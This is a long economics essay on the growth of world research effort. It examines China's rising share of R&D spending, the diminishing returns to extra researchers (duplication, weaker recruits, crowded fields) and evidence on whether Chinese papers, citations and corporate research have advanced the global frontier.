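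| How Chinese research is valued | China's effort as a share of America's, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | about 50% |
| Purchasing power, 2020 estimate | 90–95% |
| Purchasing power, 2024 estimate | 102% |
| Income per person | about 320% |

The last figure is probably too high. It assumes that researchers' pay is the same multiple of average income in both countries, and that a lower Chinese wage buys equally productive work. But purchasing power parities probably understate China's research input, because they are designed for the whole economy and research uses a lot of labour, which is cheap in China relative to most goods. China's effective number of researchers is therefore probably between one and three times America's. This comparison doesn't measure how much those researchers add to the world's knowledge.

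### China's share of world growth

The growth rate of world research is the average of the regional growth rates, weighted by each region's share. If a country with 30 percent of the world's research expands by 8 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, world research grows by 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 percent. Real figures give almost the same result:

| Economy | Share of world research | Growth after inflation | Contribution to world growth |
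|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29.6% | 8.7% | 2.6 points |
| United States | 29.0% | 3.4% | 1.0 point |
| European Union | 17.6% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Japan | 6.7% | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Other countries | 17.1% | 3% (assumed) | 0.5 points |
| World | 100% | | 4.5% |

The Chinese growth rate is the OECD's for 2023, as quoted in Worlddidac's *Global R&D Transitions*, and the others are for 2024. The 3 percent for other countries is a guess. Using 1 percent instead would lower total growth to 4.1 percent, and using 5 percent would raise it to 4.8 percent. China accounts for more than half of world growth in all three cases. Growth outside China is about 2.7 percent a year.

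At market exchange rates, China's share would be only about a fifth, and world growth would be about 4 percent. The choice of exchange rate greatly affects China's rank but has much less effect on world growth.

Liu's report gives average growth rates since 2020 of 10.0 percent a year for China and 8.4 percent for the United States. China's figure matches the rise in yuan spending before adjusting for inflation, and the report's other figures appear to be calculated the same way. American prices rose quickly in those years while Chinese prices barely rose, so most of the gap in real growth doesn't show up in these figures.

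The historical shares show how much China has added in the past. If China's share of world research is s, the rest of the world accounts for 1 − s, and the amount by which China raised world growth above that of the rest is

extra growth per year = [ln(1 − s at the start) − ln(1 − s at the end)] ÷ years

China's share rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 16.2 percent in 2010, and its faster growth added 1.3 percentage points a year to world growth. By 2024 its share had reached 29.6 percent, and its faster growth had added 1.2 points a year since 2010. This contribution hardly changed because China's share was larger in the second period, even though China went from growing about 13 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world to growing less than 6 points faster.

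The 4.5 percent growth rate in spending overstates the growth in research effort, because researchers' pay usually rises faster than prices. Dividing spending by income per person corrects for this, so measured effort depends on research's share of GDP and on population. China's research spending rose from 2.36 percent of GDP in 2020 to 2.80 percent in 2025, or 3.5 percent a year, while its population barely changed. In the OECD the share has stayed at 2.7 percent since 2020, so effort grew only as fast as population, by well under 1 percent a year. China and the OECD have roughly equal populations and spend similar shares of GDP on research, so their combined effort grew by about 2 percent a year.

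This growth rate is less than half the 4.3 percent that Bloom and colleagues found for the United States, which is its closest equivalent. Headcounts give a much higher figure, with China's research staff growing by 8.7 percent a year. The measures differ because China's spending per research worker rose more slowly than its average income. Laboratories may have hired more junior staff, or the surveys may have started counting people they used to miss. World research effort is still growing, but the rate could be anywhere from 2 to 5 percent a year.

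### A forecast from 2014

In January 2014 John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and Jones asked in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* how long the United States could keep growing at its usual 2 percent a year. They used the semi-endogenous model to break down the growth of output per hour between 1950 and 2007.

Better education and other improvements in workforce quality contributed 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 20 percent of the total. The rising share of workers in research across the advanced countries contributed 1.2 points, or 58 percent. Population growth in those countries contributed 0.4 points, or 21 percent, because more people produce more ideas.

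The figures for research depend on how strongly it affects technology. Fernald and Jones estimated that the number of researchers had grown by 4.2 percent a year and technology by 1.61 percent. Each 1 percent increase in researchers therefore eventually raises technology by 0.38 percent (1.61 divided by 4.2), which corresponds to a β of about 2.6. They multiplied 0.38 by each source of growth in the number of researchers. Population growth accounted for about 1 percentage point of the 4.2, and the rising share of people in research accounted for the other 3 or so.

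On this accounting, more than three-quarters of American growth came from sources that must eventually run out. Schooling rose much more slowly for Americans born after 1950 than for earlier generations, and it had stopped rising for the youngest. The share of workers in research cannot rise above 100 percent. Only population growth could continue indefinitely, and alone it would give the United States growth of 0.4 percent, a fifth of its usual rate.

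Erdil and colleagues' objection to the estimates of β applies here too. If research mattered less than Fernald and Jones assumed, its slowdown would also matter less.

Fernald and Jones did not expect the slowdown to arrive soon, concluding that the number of researchers in the world would probably grow rapidly "for at least the next several decades". China and India had more than a third of the world's people but had contributed almost nothing to the frontier of technology in the previous 50 years. China produced almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it was producing 25 percent more than the United States.

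The first decade fits the forecast for China. Its research spending, adjusted for prices, rose from 72 percent of the American level to about the same level, and its research staff is still growing by more than 6 percent a year. Research growth in the rest of the world has slowed as expected, judging by spending, and China's growth has offset the slowdown.

The number of researchers in rich countries grew faster than expected. In the average OECD country, researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of workers. That is growth of about 3.6 percent a year, at least as fast as the growth in researchers' share that Fernald and Jones found for 1950 to 2007. The true rate could be a good deal lower, because both percentages are rounded and the average gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States. Still, these figures show no sign that rich countries have run out of people to hire.

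India has contributed much less so far. The OECD finds that engineers, scientists and software professionals make up less than 2 percent of India's workers, compared with about 7 percent in the OECD and the European Union. This weakens the forecast for the past decade but strengthens it for later ones, because most of India's potential researchers have yet to start doing research.

The forecast was about the number of researchers, not whether American growth would stay at 2 percent. A decade of rapid hiring in China cannot show whether the additional researchers have had the effect the model predicts.

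### Limits on money

Research spending can grow faster than the economy only while its share of GDP is rising. In China, that share has been rising by 3.5 percent a year. At that pace, it would reach the current American level, 3.4 percent of GDP, in about six years, and South Korea's 5.1 percent in about 18. Among OECD countries, only Israel spends a larger share, at 6.8 percent.

The European Union's research spending has stayed at 2.1 percent of GDP since 2020, so spending can level off well below Korea's share. Government research budgets in the OECD fell by 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024. In the nine countries with early figures for 2025, they fell by more than 5 percent, including 7.9 percent in the United States. Total research spending still grew in 2024 because businesses carry out 73 percent of the OECD's research.

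Chinese companies account for an even larger share, 77 percent. Their research spending rose 7.7 percent in 2025, while government spending on science and technology rose 4.4 percent. China's future research growth therefore depends heavily on whether its companies continue to find research profitable.

### Limits on people

China can still move many workers into research. Output per worker in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2025 implies a workforce of about 750 million. On that basis, research staff make up about 1.1 percent of China's workers, compared with almost 1.6 percent in the average OECD country. Researchers alone make up about 0.45 percent of workers in China and 1.1 percent in the average OECD country.

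If China's research staff keep growing at the 2025 rate of 6.6 percent a year and the workforce stays the same size, China will reach the OECD average for all research staff in about six years and the average for researchers alone in about 14. Catching up in spending would take about as long, and the fast growth would end between the early 2030s and the early 2040s.

China could exceed the OECD average for the share of workers in research. Five countries with full data (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and South Korea) have shares above 2 percent. But moving from the OECD average to 2 percent would increase China's research staff by only a quarter, which is about four years of growth at its current rate.

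Nobody knows what share of people could do useful research. If researchers' share of workers in the average OECD country kept rising by 3.6 percent a year, it would pass 10 percent in about 60 years and reach 100 percent in under 130. Long before it reached 100 percent, universities would have to train people with little talent for research or interest in it.

The size of the population ultimately limits the number of researchers. China had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, 3.39 million fewer than a year earlier. This fall of 0.24 percent a year hardly affects research while the number of research staff is growing by more than 6 percent. It will matter more once the share of China's population working in research stops rising, and by then the population will probably be shrinking faster, as smaller generations reach childbearing age.

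Jones studied this case in *The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population* (2022). A constant number of researchers never brings progress to a stop in his model, but a shrinking number puts a ceiling on technology. If research effort falls by η percent a year, and technology is growing at g0 when the decline begins, then

highest possible technology ÷ today's technology = (1 + β · g0 / (λ · η))^(1/β)

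With β = 3, λ = 1 and technology currently growing by 1.5 percent a year, a 1 percent yearly decline in research effort limits technology to about 1.8 times today's level. A decline of 0.24 percent a year, China's current rate of population loss, limits it to 2.7 times. Technology reaches a limit because the total amount of future research is finite. For example, if there are a million researchers this year and their number falls by 1 percent every year, all their work from now on adds up to 100 million researcher-years.

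The ceiling depends on the number of researchers in the whole world, so growth can continue while China shrinks if other countries add researchers. The ceiling also applies only if people do the research, which machines might change. A country can delay the decline by educating more people or moving more of them into research.

### Catching up is a transition

China's research spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate indefinitely. Suppose it continued to grow by 8.7 percent a year and the rest of the world's by 2.7 percent. By 2044 China would account for 57 percent of the world's research spending, and growth in the world total would have risen from 4.5 to 6.1 percent a year. If China's economy grew by 4 percent a year, China would by then be spending 6.5 percent of its GDP on research, nearly Israel's share. After another 20 years at these rates, the share would be almost 16 percent.

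China's catch-up with the United States has already slowed. At market exchange rates, its research spending rose from 8 percent of the American level in 2004 to 44 percent in 2014, but only to 50 percent in 2024. The yuan's fall against the dollar in the second decade explains some of the slowdown, but China's lead in growth also fell by more than half when measured by price-adjusted shares.

Once a country has caught up, its research can grow more slowly than the rest of the world's, as Japan's has. Japan spends a larger share of its GDP on research than America does, so by that measure it has little catching up left to do. Between 2000 and 2024, its share of world research fell from 14.3 to 6.7 percent.

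Suppose instead that China's lead in growth, now about 6 percentage points, shrinks steadily to zero over the next 20 years. China's share of world research would level off at about 43 percent. World research effort would end up 24 percent higher than if China had grown only as fast as everyone else from today, and would then grow at the same rate as the rest of the world. With λ = 1 and a β of 3.1, technology would eventually be about 7 percent more advanced as a result.

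The same calculation for the past gives a slightly larger effect. China's rise since 2000 has made world research spending 35 percent higher than it would have been if China had only kept pace with other countries. That would eventually raise the level of technology by about 10 percent, if research in China advances the frontier as much as the same amount of research elsewhere.

These are level effects, and they can support growth for decades before they fade. Taking the spending figures at face value, research effort growing by 4.5 percent a year supports technology growth of about 1.5 percent, while effort growing by 2.7 percent supports about 0.9 percent. If China's lead disappeared overnight, Jones's formula implies that growth would take about 17 years to fall halfway to the lower rate. The lead will probably shrink gradually, so the slowdown would take longer. India could postpone it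 by expanding its research as China has done, but after India no other country is large enough to do the same.

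## What one more researcher adds

The estimates of China's effect on world technology assumed that twice as much research effort brings twice the progress. In practice, extra researchers usually add less than that. How much less depends on λ, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 percent. For larger increases, before difficulty has had time to rise,

pace after ÷ pace before = (effort after ÷ effort before)^λ

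| λ | Effort doubles | Effort rises tenfold | Effort rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the pace | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an exponent of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so they expect a hundredfold increase in effort to speed up research "around 30x". Making research ten times as fast would take 21.5 times the effort.

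λ also compares the latest recruit with the average researcher. Suppose 1,000 researchers make 1,000 discoveries a year and λ is 0.75. One more researcher raises the total by 0.75 discoveries. That person may still make one discovery a year, like everyone else, but a quarter of it would have come from colleagues anyway.

### Duplication

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most obvious reason for a λ below 1 is that researchers accidentally repeat one another's work. In a simple model of this, a field has 100 promising problems, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others have chosen. On average, 50 teams cover 40 different problems, 100 teams cover 63, 200 cover 87 and 400 cover 98. The first doubling increases the number of problems covered by 60 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The last increases it by only 13 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about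 0.2. In this model, λ falls as more teams join the field.

Real teams talk to one another, which reduces duplication, but they also crowd into the problems that promise the most fame or profit. Some duplicated work is still useful, because a second result is a check on the first and a race can lead to an earlier discovery. A team that is equally likely to finish at any time in the next two years takes 12 months on average, while the faster of two such teams takes an average of eight.

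### Weaker recruits

Studies from the 1970s, cited in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), found that about 15 percent of scientists wrote about half of all articles. If a field doubled in size by hiring only people as productive as the other 85 percent, it would publish 59 percent more articles.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated the extent of this kind of recruitment in the United States by counting scientists and engineers who reported research or development as their main activity. The number of these researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

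Nobody has comparable ability tests for the researchers of 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. When a profession takes in weaker recruits, its members' earnings should spread out, and researchers' earnings did. In surveys that followed the same graduates for several years, people who moved into or out of research earned about 6 percent less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people at the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. In other graduate jobs, people who moved in or out earned about 17 percent more than those who stayed.

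Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these patterns. In it, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. The model implies that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) later extended the period to 2021 and found a fall of 53 percent. The main cause was the expansion of college education, which brought less able students into the pool of graduates. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which slightly offset the fall.

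If these estimates are right, the sixfold growth in the number of researchers raised total research ability only threefold. Researchers' share of the labour force rose by a factor of about 2.3, but because their average ability halved, research ability per worker rose by only about a fifth. Most of the growth in America's effective research labour would then have come from a larger workforce.

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by an average wage, but that does not remove this effect if the wage falls along with ability. Suppose 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, and a generation later 200 researchers, each half as able, earn $50,000 each. Spending is $10 million in both years. Dividing it by researchers' average wage gives 100 researchers in the first year and 200 in the second, although their total ability has not changed.

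The 49 percent figure depends on the model and on pay being a good guide to research ability. Other evidence points in the same direction. Ekerdt and Wu compared test scores from two national surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers scored lower in the later survey, and their scores varied more, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the government expanded doctoral places after 2002.

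Patents show a similar pattern. After adjusting for the year of the patent, Ekerdt and Wu found that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They note that inexperience could explain some of the gap.

Average ability falls only while researchers' share of the workforce is rising, so Ekerdt and Wu call this recruitment effect "transitional". The duplication represented by a low λ depends instead on the number of researchers, and it keeps getting worse as the population grows. Earlier studies attributed the whole decline in research productivity to harder problems. Once Ekerdt and Wu remove the recruitment effect, long-run growth in the standard models is 1.85 times as high, or about half a percentage point a year higher in Charles Jones's model.

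MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the study as showing that falling ability explains around half of the apparent duplication, which would bring λ closer to 1. This reading is loose because Ekerdt and Wu estimated ability, not λ, and carefully separate the two.

### The burden of knowledge

New researchers have more to learn than their predecessors did, even if they are just as able. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) developed this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, master a narrower field, or do both. Specialists then need collaborators to solve problems that one person could once have solved alone.

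Benjamin Jones tested this by matching American patents from 1975 to 1999 with inventors' dates of birth. Each decade, inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 percent, and inventors became about 6 percent less likely to switch fields. In areas with more prior knowledge, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were no older at their first patent.

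Larger teams reduce output per researcher more than shorter careers do. A delay of 0.6 years shortens a 40-year career by only 1.5 percent, while a team that grows by 17 percent and still produces one patent yields 15 percent fewer patents per member. This comparison assumes that patents are worth the same as before, but a patent from a larger team may well be worth more.

The burden of knowledge depends on how much people already know, so it belongs to β. Doubling a field's staff overnight would not change how much each new recruit has to learn. The burden is also hard to distinguish from weaker recruitment. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that it could explain some of the drop in patent citations if experience now adds less to an inventor's output because there is more to learn.

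### Crowded fields

A new idea helps other researchers only if they notice it. Johan Chu and James Evans studied this problem in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

In larger fields, the most-cited papers received a larger share of citations. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 8.6 percent of citations, compared with 16.7 percent when they published about 100,000 a year. The most-cited papers also tended to keep their places from year to year, so new work seldom displaced them. Chu and Evans suggest that readers and reviewers who face too many papers rely on well-known ones and judge new work by how it relates to them.

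This effect depends on how many people are publishing at once, so it would lower λ. But citations measure attention, which is an imperfect guide to progress. A field may keep citing the same papers because it has settled its basic questions, and an engineer can use a new circuit design that never becomes famous. The study is better evidence that large fields rarely change direction than that their members achieve little.

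### What larger numbers make possible

Other effects raise λ. In the duplication model, 200 teams working on 100 problems solve 87 of them. If the extra teams bring another 100 problems, the 200 teams solve about 127. That is almost exactly twice as many as 100 teams solve with 100 problems, so λ is very close to 1. Specialisation has a similar effect. In a field of ten people, each has to cover a wide area, while a field of a thousand can support experts on a single protein or a single kind of equation.

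Larger fields can also spread fixed costs across more laboratories. If a company spends $10 million designing a new microscope, it has to recover $100,000 from each of 100 laboratories, but only $10,000 from each of 1,000. A large field can therefore support instruments, software and databases that nobody would make for a small one. Where these gains outweigh the losses from duplicated work, λ can exceed 1.

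Migration can test which forces are stronger, because it can change the number of researchers in a field suddenly, for reasons that have little to do with the field's prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two studies of migration as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research. In one, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, and found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the gain came from new inventors whom the émigrés attracted, and existing inventors did not become much more productive.

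George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1992 published less. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total number of papers grew much.

Chemical companies could hire more people and open new laboratories, whereas mathematics departments had a limited number of posts. The contrast suggests that λ depends on whether jobs and equipment grow with the supply of talent. A country that trains more scientists without paying for more research may mostly replace some scientists with others.

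### People who never had the chance

Recruiting more researchers lowers their average ability only if the profession has already taken the most able candidates, and many able people never get the chance to become researchers. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule tried to measure this loss in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) by following several thousand teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000.

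Each extra point a competitor scored on the 42-point test was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. But among competitors with the same score, those from low-income countries later published about 34 percent fewer papers and received about 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

Some of those who left mathematics may have done valuable work elsewhere, so the gap may not all be a loss to the world. But the study includes only teenagers already picked for a national team, so it misses equally gifted children whose schools never taught them enough mathematics to compete.

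Opening research to a new population largely avoids the recruitment problem. Imagine a country with 100 million workers whose most able 1 percent, a million people, all do research. If it doubles its researchers by admitting the next percent, the recruits will all be less able than the people already there. But if a second country of the same size, which has done no research until now, adds its own most able million, they will be as good as the first million and include just as many exceptional people. Average ability doesn't fall in this case because, as Ekerdt and Wu found, it depends on researchers' share of the workforce, and researchers are still 1 percent of the combined workforce.

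The example assumes that the new country is as good at finding and training talent as the old one. If families' wealth decides who gets into university, the new researchers will be less able than they could have been. The gain is also smaller if the country's best scientists have already emigrated. Duplication and crowding still depend on the total number of researchers, wherever they come from.

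American immigration gives a rough idea of the size of the benefit. Foreign-born workers rose from about 6 to 18 percent of the American labour force between 1970 and 2021. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' ability fell by 38 percent in that period if immigrants and natives have the same average ability. The fall shrinks to 32 percent if they attribute every difference between the groups' pay and careers to ability. But that assumption implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95 percent of American-born workers, which they consider extremely implausible, so they treat the smaller fall as a bound at best.

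China has more to gain than these figures suggest, because its entry into research added a whole population from which to recruit. Only about 0.45 percent of its workers are researchers, which is below the American share in 1960, although the definitions differ. China should therefore still be able to recruit very able people, if its schools and universities find them. How well it uses them depends partly on how it distributes research money.

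### Why estimates of λ differ so much

Published estimates of λ range widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Charles Jones and John Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson use 0.4 for research labour, which they say agrees with their survey of existing estimates. Their figure applies when a field adds people but no equipment, so it should be lower than a λ for research effort as a whole.

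Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, cover β and λ. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) examined how much past discoveries help new research. Erdil and colleagues summarise its answer as weakly diminishing returns, which means a β between 0 and 1. A companion analysis by the same two economists looked at research inputs and found an average λ of only about 0.2, which implies much more strongly diminishing returns than a λ of 0.4 or 0.75. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured inputs by labour, and were lower in studies confined to rich countries. There was also some evidence of publication bias, meaning journals may have favoured certain results.

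A β below 1 and the estimate of about 3 for the American economy can describe the same history, because we can infer the ratio of β to λ from the data but learn very little about either one separately. If research effort grows by 4.5 percent a year and technology by a steady 1.5 percent, β must be three times λ. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 fits, and so does a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.6.

Erdil and colleagues show how serious this is for the American figures that Bloom and colleagues used. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that their correlation is 0.974, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. When an analyst tries to separate the two parameters, a correlation of ρ shrinks the useful number of observations from n to about

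n × (1 − ρ²)

With 67 years of data, that leaves about three observations. The best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.4, but the standard errors (the typical size of the error in each estimate) are about 0.8 and 2.5. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slowed progress. Across the other 94, the ratio λ/β was about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06.

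For the long-run growth rate, the ratio is all that matters. But λ also determines how soon a surge in research pays off. If research effort triples once and then continues to grow by 4.5 percent a year, the equation gives these gains in technology, compared with no tripling:

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.75, β = 2.25 | λ = 0.2, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace right after the tripling | 3 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
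| Technology after 15 years | 26% higher | 20% higher | 5% higher |
| After 50 years | 41% higher | 37% higher | 15% higher |
| After 100 years | 44% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Eventually | 44% higher | 44% higher | 44% higher |

If λ is 0.75, most of the eventual gain arrives within about 20 years, but if λ is 0.2, only about a third arrives within 50 years. At the lower value, even a very large increase in the number of scientists could be hard to detect in the growth figures of the following decades.

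## Whether China's research has moved the world frontier

Growth figures may take decades to show whether China's scientists have sped up world technology, but papers, patents and company accounts give earlier evidence. Research in China offsets the rising difficulty of research elsewhere if its findings are new to the world, good enough to build on, and used outside China. Research that fails these tests can still make China richer by helping it catch up with known technology. A Chinese factory that learns to make a battery as good as one already on sale in South Korea becomes more productive, but the world's best battery is no better than before.

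### How much China publishes

In *Bigger Than You Thought*, Xie and Freeman attributed 36 percent of the world's scientific papers in 2016 to China, twice the usual estimate. The usual method divides credit for a paper according to its authors' addresses, which gives China 18 percent of the papers in Scopus, a large database of international journals.

Xie and Freeman thought China also deserved some credit for Chinese researchers working abroad. They gave half the credit for each author to the country of the author's address and half to the country suggested by the author's name. If a paper has six authors, all working outside China, and three have Chinese names, China gets a quarter of the credit. To leave out most people of Chinese descent born elsewhere, they checked first names too, so a Qing Yang counted as Chinese but a David Yang did not. Splitting the credit this way raised China's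 share to 23.3 percent.

They then added the Chinese-language journals missing from Scopus. These published about 1.6 million papers in 2016, roughly as many as the whole of Scopus. Counting them equally would have given China 62 percent of the world's papers. But they are shorter, and researchers cite them much less. Chinese-language papers from 2013 received an average of 2.28 citations by 2016, compared with 11.31 for papers in Scopus, so Xie and Freeman counted each one as 0.20 of a Scopus paper. For every 100 papers in Scopus, this adds the equivalent of 20 Chinese-language papers:

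China's share = (23.3 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 36 percent

Neither addition helps much in judging what China's own expansion did for the frontier. A Chinese-born chemist working in Boston on an American grant contributes to world science but is not part of the growth of research in China. Without the credit for Chinese names, the same calculation gives 32 percent.

Scientists abroad also rarely cited the Chinese-language papers. By Xie and Freeman's estimates, the 2013 papers received about 3.8 million citations, but only 32,000 came from international journals, fewer than one for every 50 papers. Chinese-language papers cited international ones about a hundred times as often as the reverse, so knowledge flowed mostly into China. The original 18 percent is therefore a better guide to how much Chinese work scientists elsewhere could draw on in 2016.

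China's share counted by address alone has since risen almost to the higher estimate. *The Geography of Science* (Nagaraj and Yao, 2026) examined 44 million papers and found that China produced 32 percent of those published in 2022. The American share fell from 40 percent in 1980 to 15 percent in 2022.

### Highly cited papers

Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a routine measurement, so analysts often count only the most cited papers, assuming that scientists cite work they find useful. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* summarises the newest figures from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). Between 2022 and 2024, China produced an average of 84,392 papers a year among the world's most cited 10 percent in the natural sciences. The United States produced 29,911 and Britain 7,696. China also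 led in the top 1 percent.

Much of this lead comes from China's size. China now publishes 31 percent of the world's science and engineering papers and the United States 12 percent. The Association of American Universities reports that 1.3 percent of Chinese papers from 2022 were in the world's top 1 percent, compared with 1.7 percent of American papers. At those rates, China would have about twice as many papers in the top group. But the Chinese rate has also risen, from 0.4 percent in 2006. A Chinese paper was then less than half as likely as the average paper worldwide to reach the top 1 percent, and by 2022 it was 30 percent more likely.

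The Nature Index counts contributions to a set of prestigious journals rather than citations. The Economist's *China has become a scientific superpower* (2024) reports that China's contribution was less than a third of America's when the index began in 2014, but that China had taken the lead by 2023. According to Nature Asia, China's output in the index rose by 22.4 percent between 2024 and 2025, compared with 4.2 percent for America's.

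China does less well in the two most famous journals, *Science* and *Nature*, where The Economist found that it published far fewer papers than America. NBER's *Measuring the Explosive Growth in Chinese Research* (2018) reports that 20 percent of authors in these journals in 2016 had Chinese names, but only about 9 percent had addresses in China. Chinese scientists seem to have done much of their best work abroad at that time.

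Chinese universities also paid bonuses averaging an estimated $44,000, and as much as $165,000, to staff who published in high-impact international journals. The pressure to publish helped create a market for fake papers and "citation cartels", groups of researchers who write weak papers to cite one another. In 2020 China's science agencies said that cash payments for publications should end. Chinese researchers have since cited their own work at a lower rate, but citations given as favours by colleagues are harder to detect.

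### Citations from home

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured how often scientists cite their compatriots. They traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. Chinese articles received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, while American articles received 37.1 percent of theirs from the United States.

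A large country has more people who could cite its work, so a high figure alone does not prove favouritism. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared it with what would happen if scientists ignored nationality:

home bias = share of citations that come from home − country's share of the world's papers

China's bias was 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points, and that of the United States was 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9. India and Iran came after China, at about 23 points each. China's bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and neither its distance from other research centres nor its language explained it. The bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and grew steadily afterwards.

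Qiu and colleagues corrected the rankings by removing each country's excess domestic citations, which amounts to multiplying its total by one minus its home bias. This cuts China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million and moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. But these totals cover two decades, and China published little in the first few years, so the ranking is out of date as a description of Chinese science today.

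The correction also assumes that the excess of home citations arises because Chinese scientists cite Chinese papers too much, but it could also arise because foreign scientists cite them too little. Suppose a Chinese paper deserves 30 citations from China and 70 from elsewhere. If Chinese scientists add 40 undeserved citations, it has 70 from each. If foreign scientists instead give it 40 fewer than it deserves, it has 30 from each. Half of its citations come from China in both cases, but the total of 140 overstates its quality in the first, and the total of 60 understates it in the second.

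There is some evidence for both explanations. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, citations from home are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic, which suggests that some home citations are courtesies. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that Chinese chemistry articles received only half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. That raw comparison does not separate neglect from lower quality. Neglect also reduces what Chinese research adds to the world frontier, because a good result doesn't help foreign scientists who never read it.

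Even China's most cited papers get a growing share of their citations from within China. *Research paper status of major countries* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2025) reports NISTEP's finding that 67 percent of the citations to China's top-10-percent papers come from China, up from 41 percent a decade earlier. The American figure fell from 33 to 23 percent. About half of China's increase could reflect its growing output, since its share of the world's papers rose by some 13 percentage points over roughly the same period.

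About 29,000 of China's top papers each year, or 40 percent of them, receive at least four-fifths of their citations from within China. Without these, China would still have about 44,000, compared with some 30,000 American papers. Some of the 44,000 also count as top papers only because of citations from within China, so it is uncertain whether China would lead on a fair count, but correcting for this home bias would not make China a minor producer of good research.

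The trend is also disputed. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) argues that home bias is now falling, while Nagaraj and Yao still find that Chinese research, including work in top journals, draws its citations disproportionately from China.

### What companies got for their research

Businesses do more than three-quarters of China's research, and much of what they learn never appears in a journal. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied Bloom and colleagues' company-level method to firms listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2001 and 2019.

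| Measure of firm growth | Growth of research effort per year | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | 24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | 21.0% | −23.1% |
| Stock-market value | 21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity in China fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year, halving about every three years. In Germany, it took 13 or 14 years to halve.

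Measured research productivity fell more than four times as fast in Chinese companies as in German ones, but this does not show that their problems were becoming harder that much faster. Suppose a company with ten researchers grows by 15 percent a year, mostly by buying foreign machines and copying foreign products. If it later has a hundred researchers and still grows by 15 percent, its measured research productivity has fallen tenfold, although no discovery has become harder. It also has less left to copy as its products approach the best in the world. Boeing and Hünermund concede in a later essay for the OECD that the method credits a firm's own research with growth that came from other people's ideas, so a slowdown in such borrowing looks like a fall in research productivity.

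The decline was much slower late in the period, at 7.3 percent a year between 2010–14 and 2015–19, close to the rates for American and German companies. Boeing and Hünermund interpret this as a sign that Chinese firms were converging on the research frontier. A slower expansion of research would have had the same effect, so the evidence for convergence is suggestive at best.

Some of the spending that companies reported as research may also have been for other things. The share of listed companies in the study that reported any research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second. China lets companies deduct 150 percent of their research spending from taxable profits, and a study by Chen and colleagues found that many companies responded to tax incentives by relabelling ordinary expenses as research.

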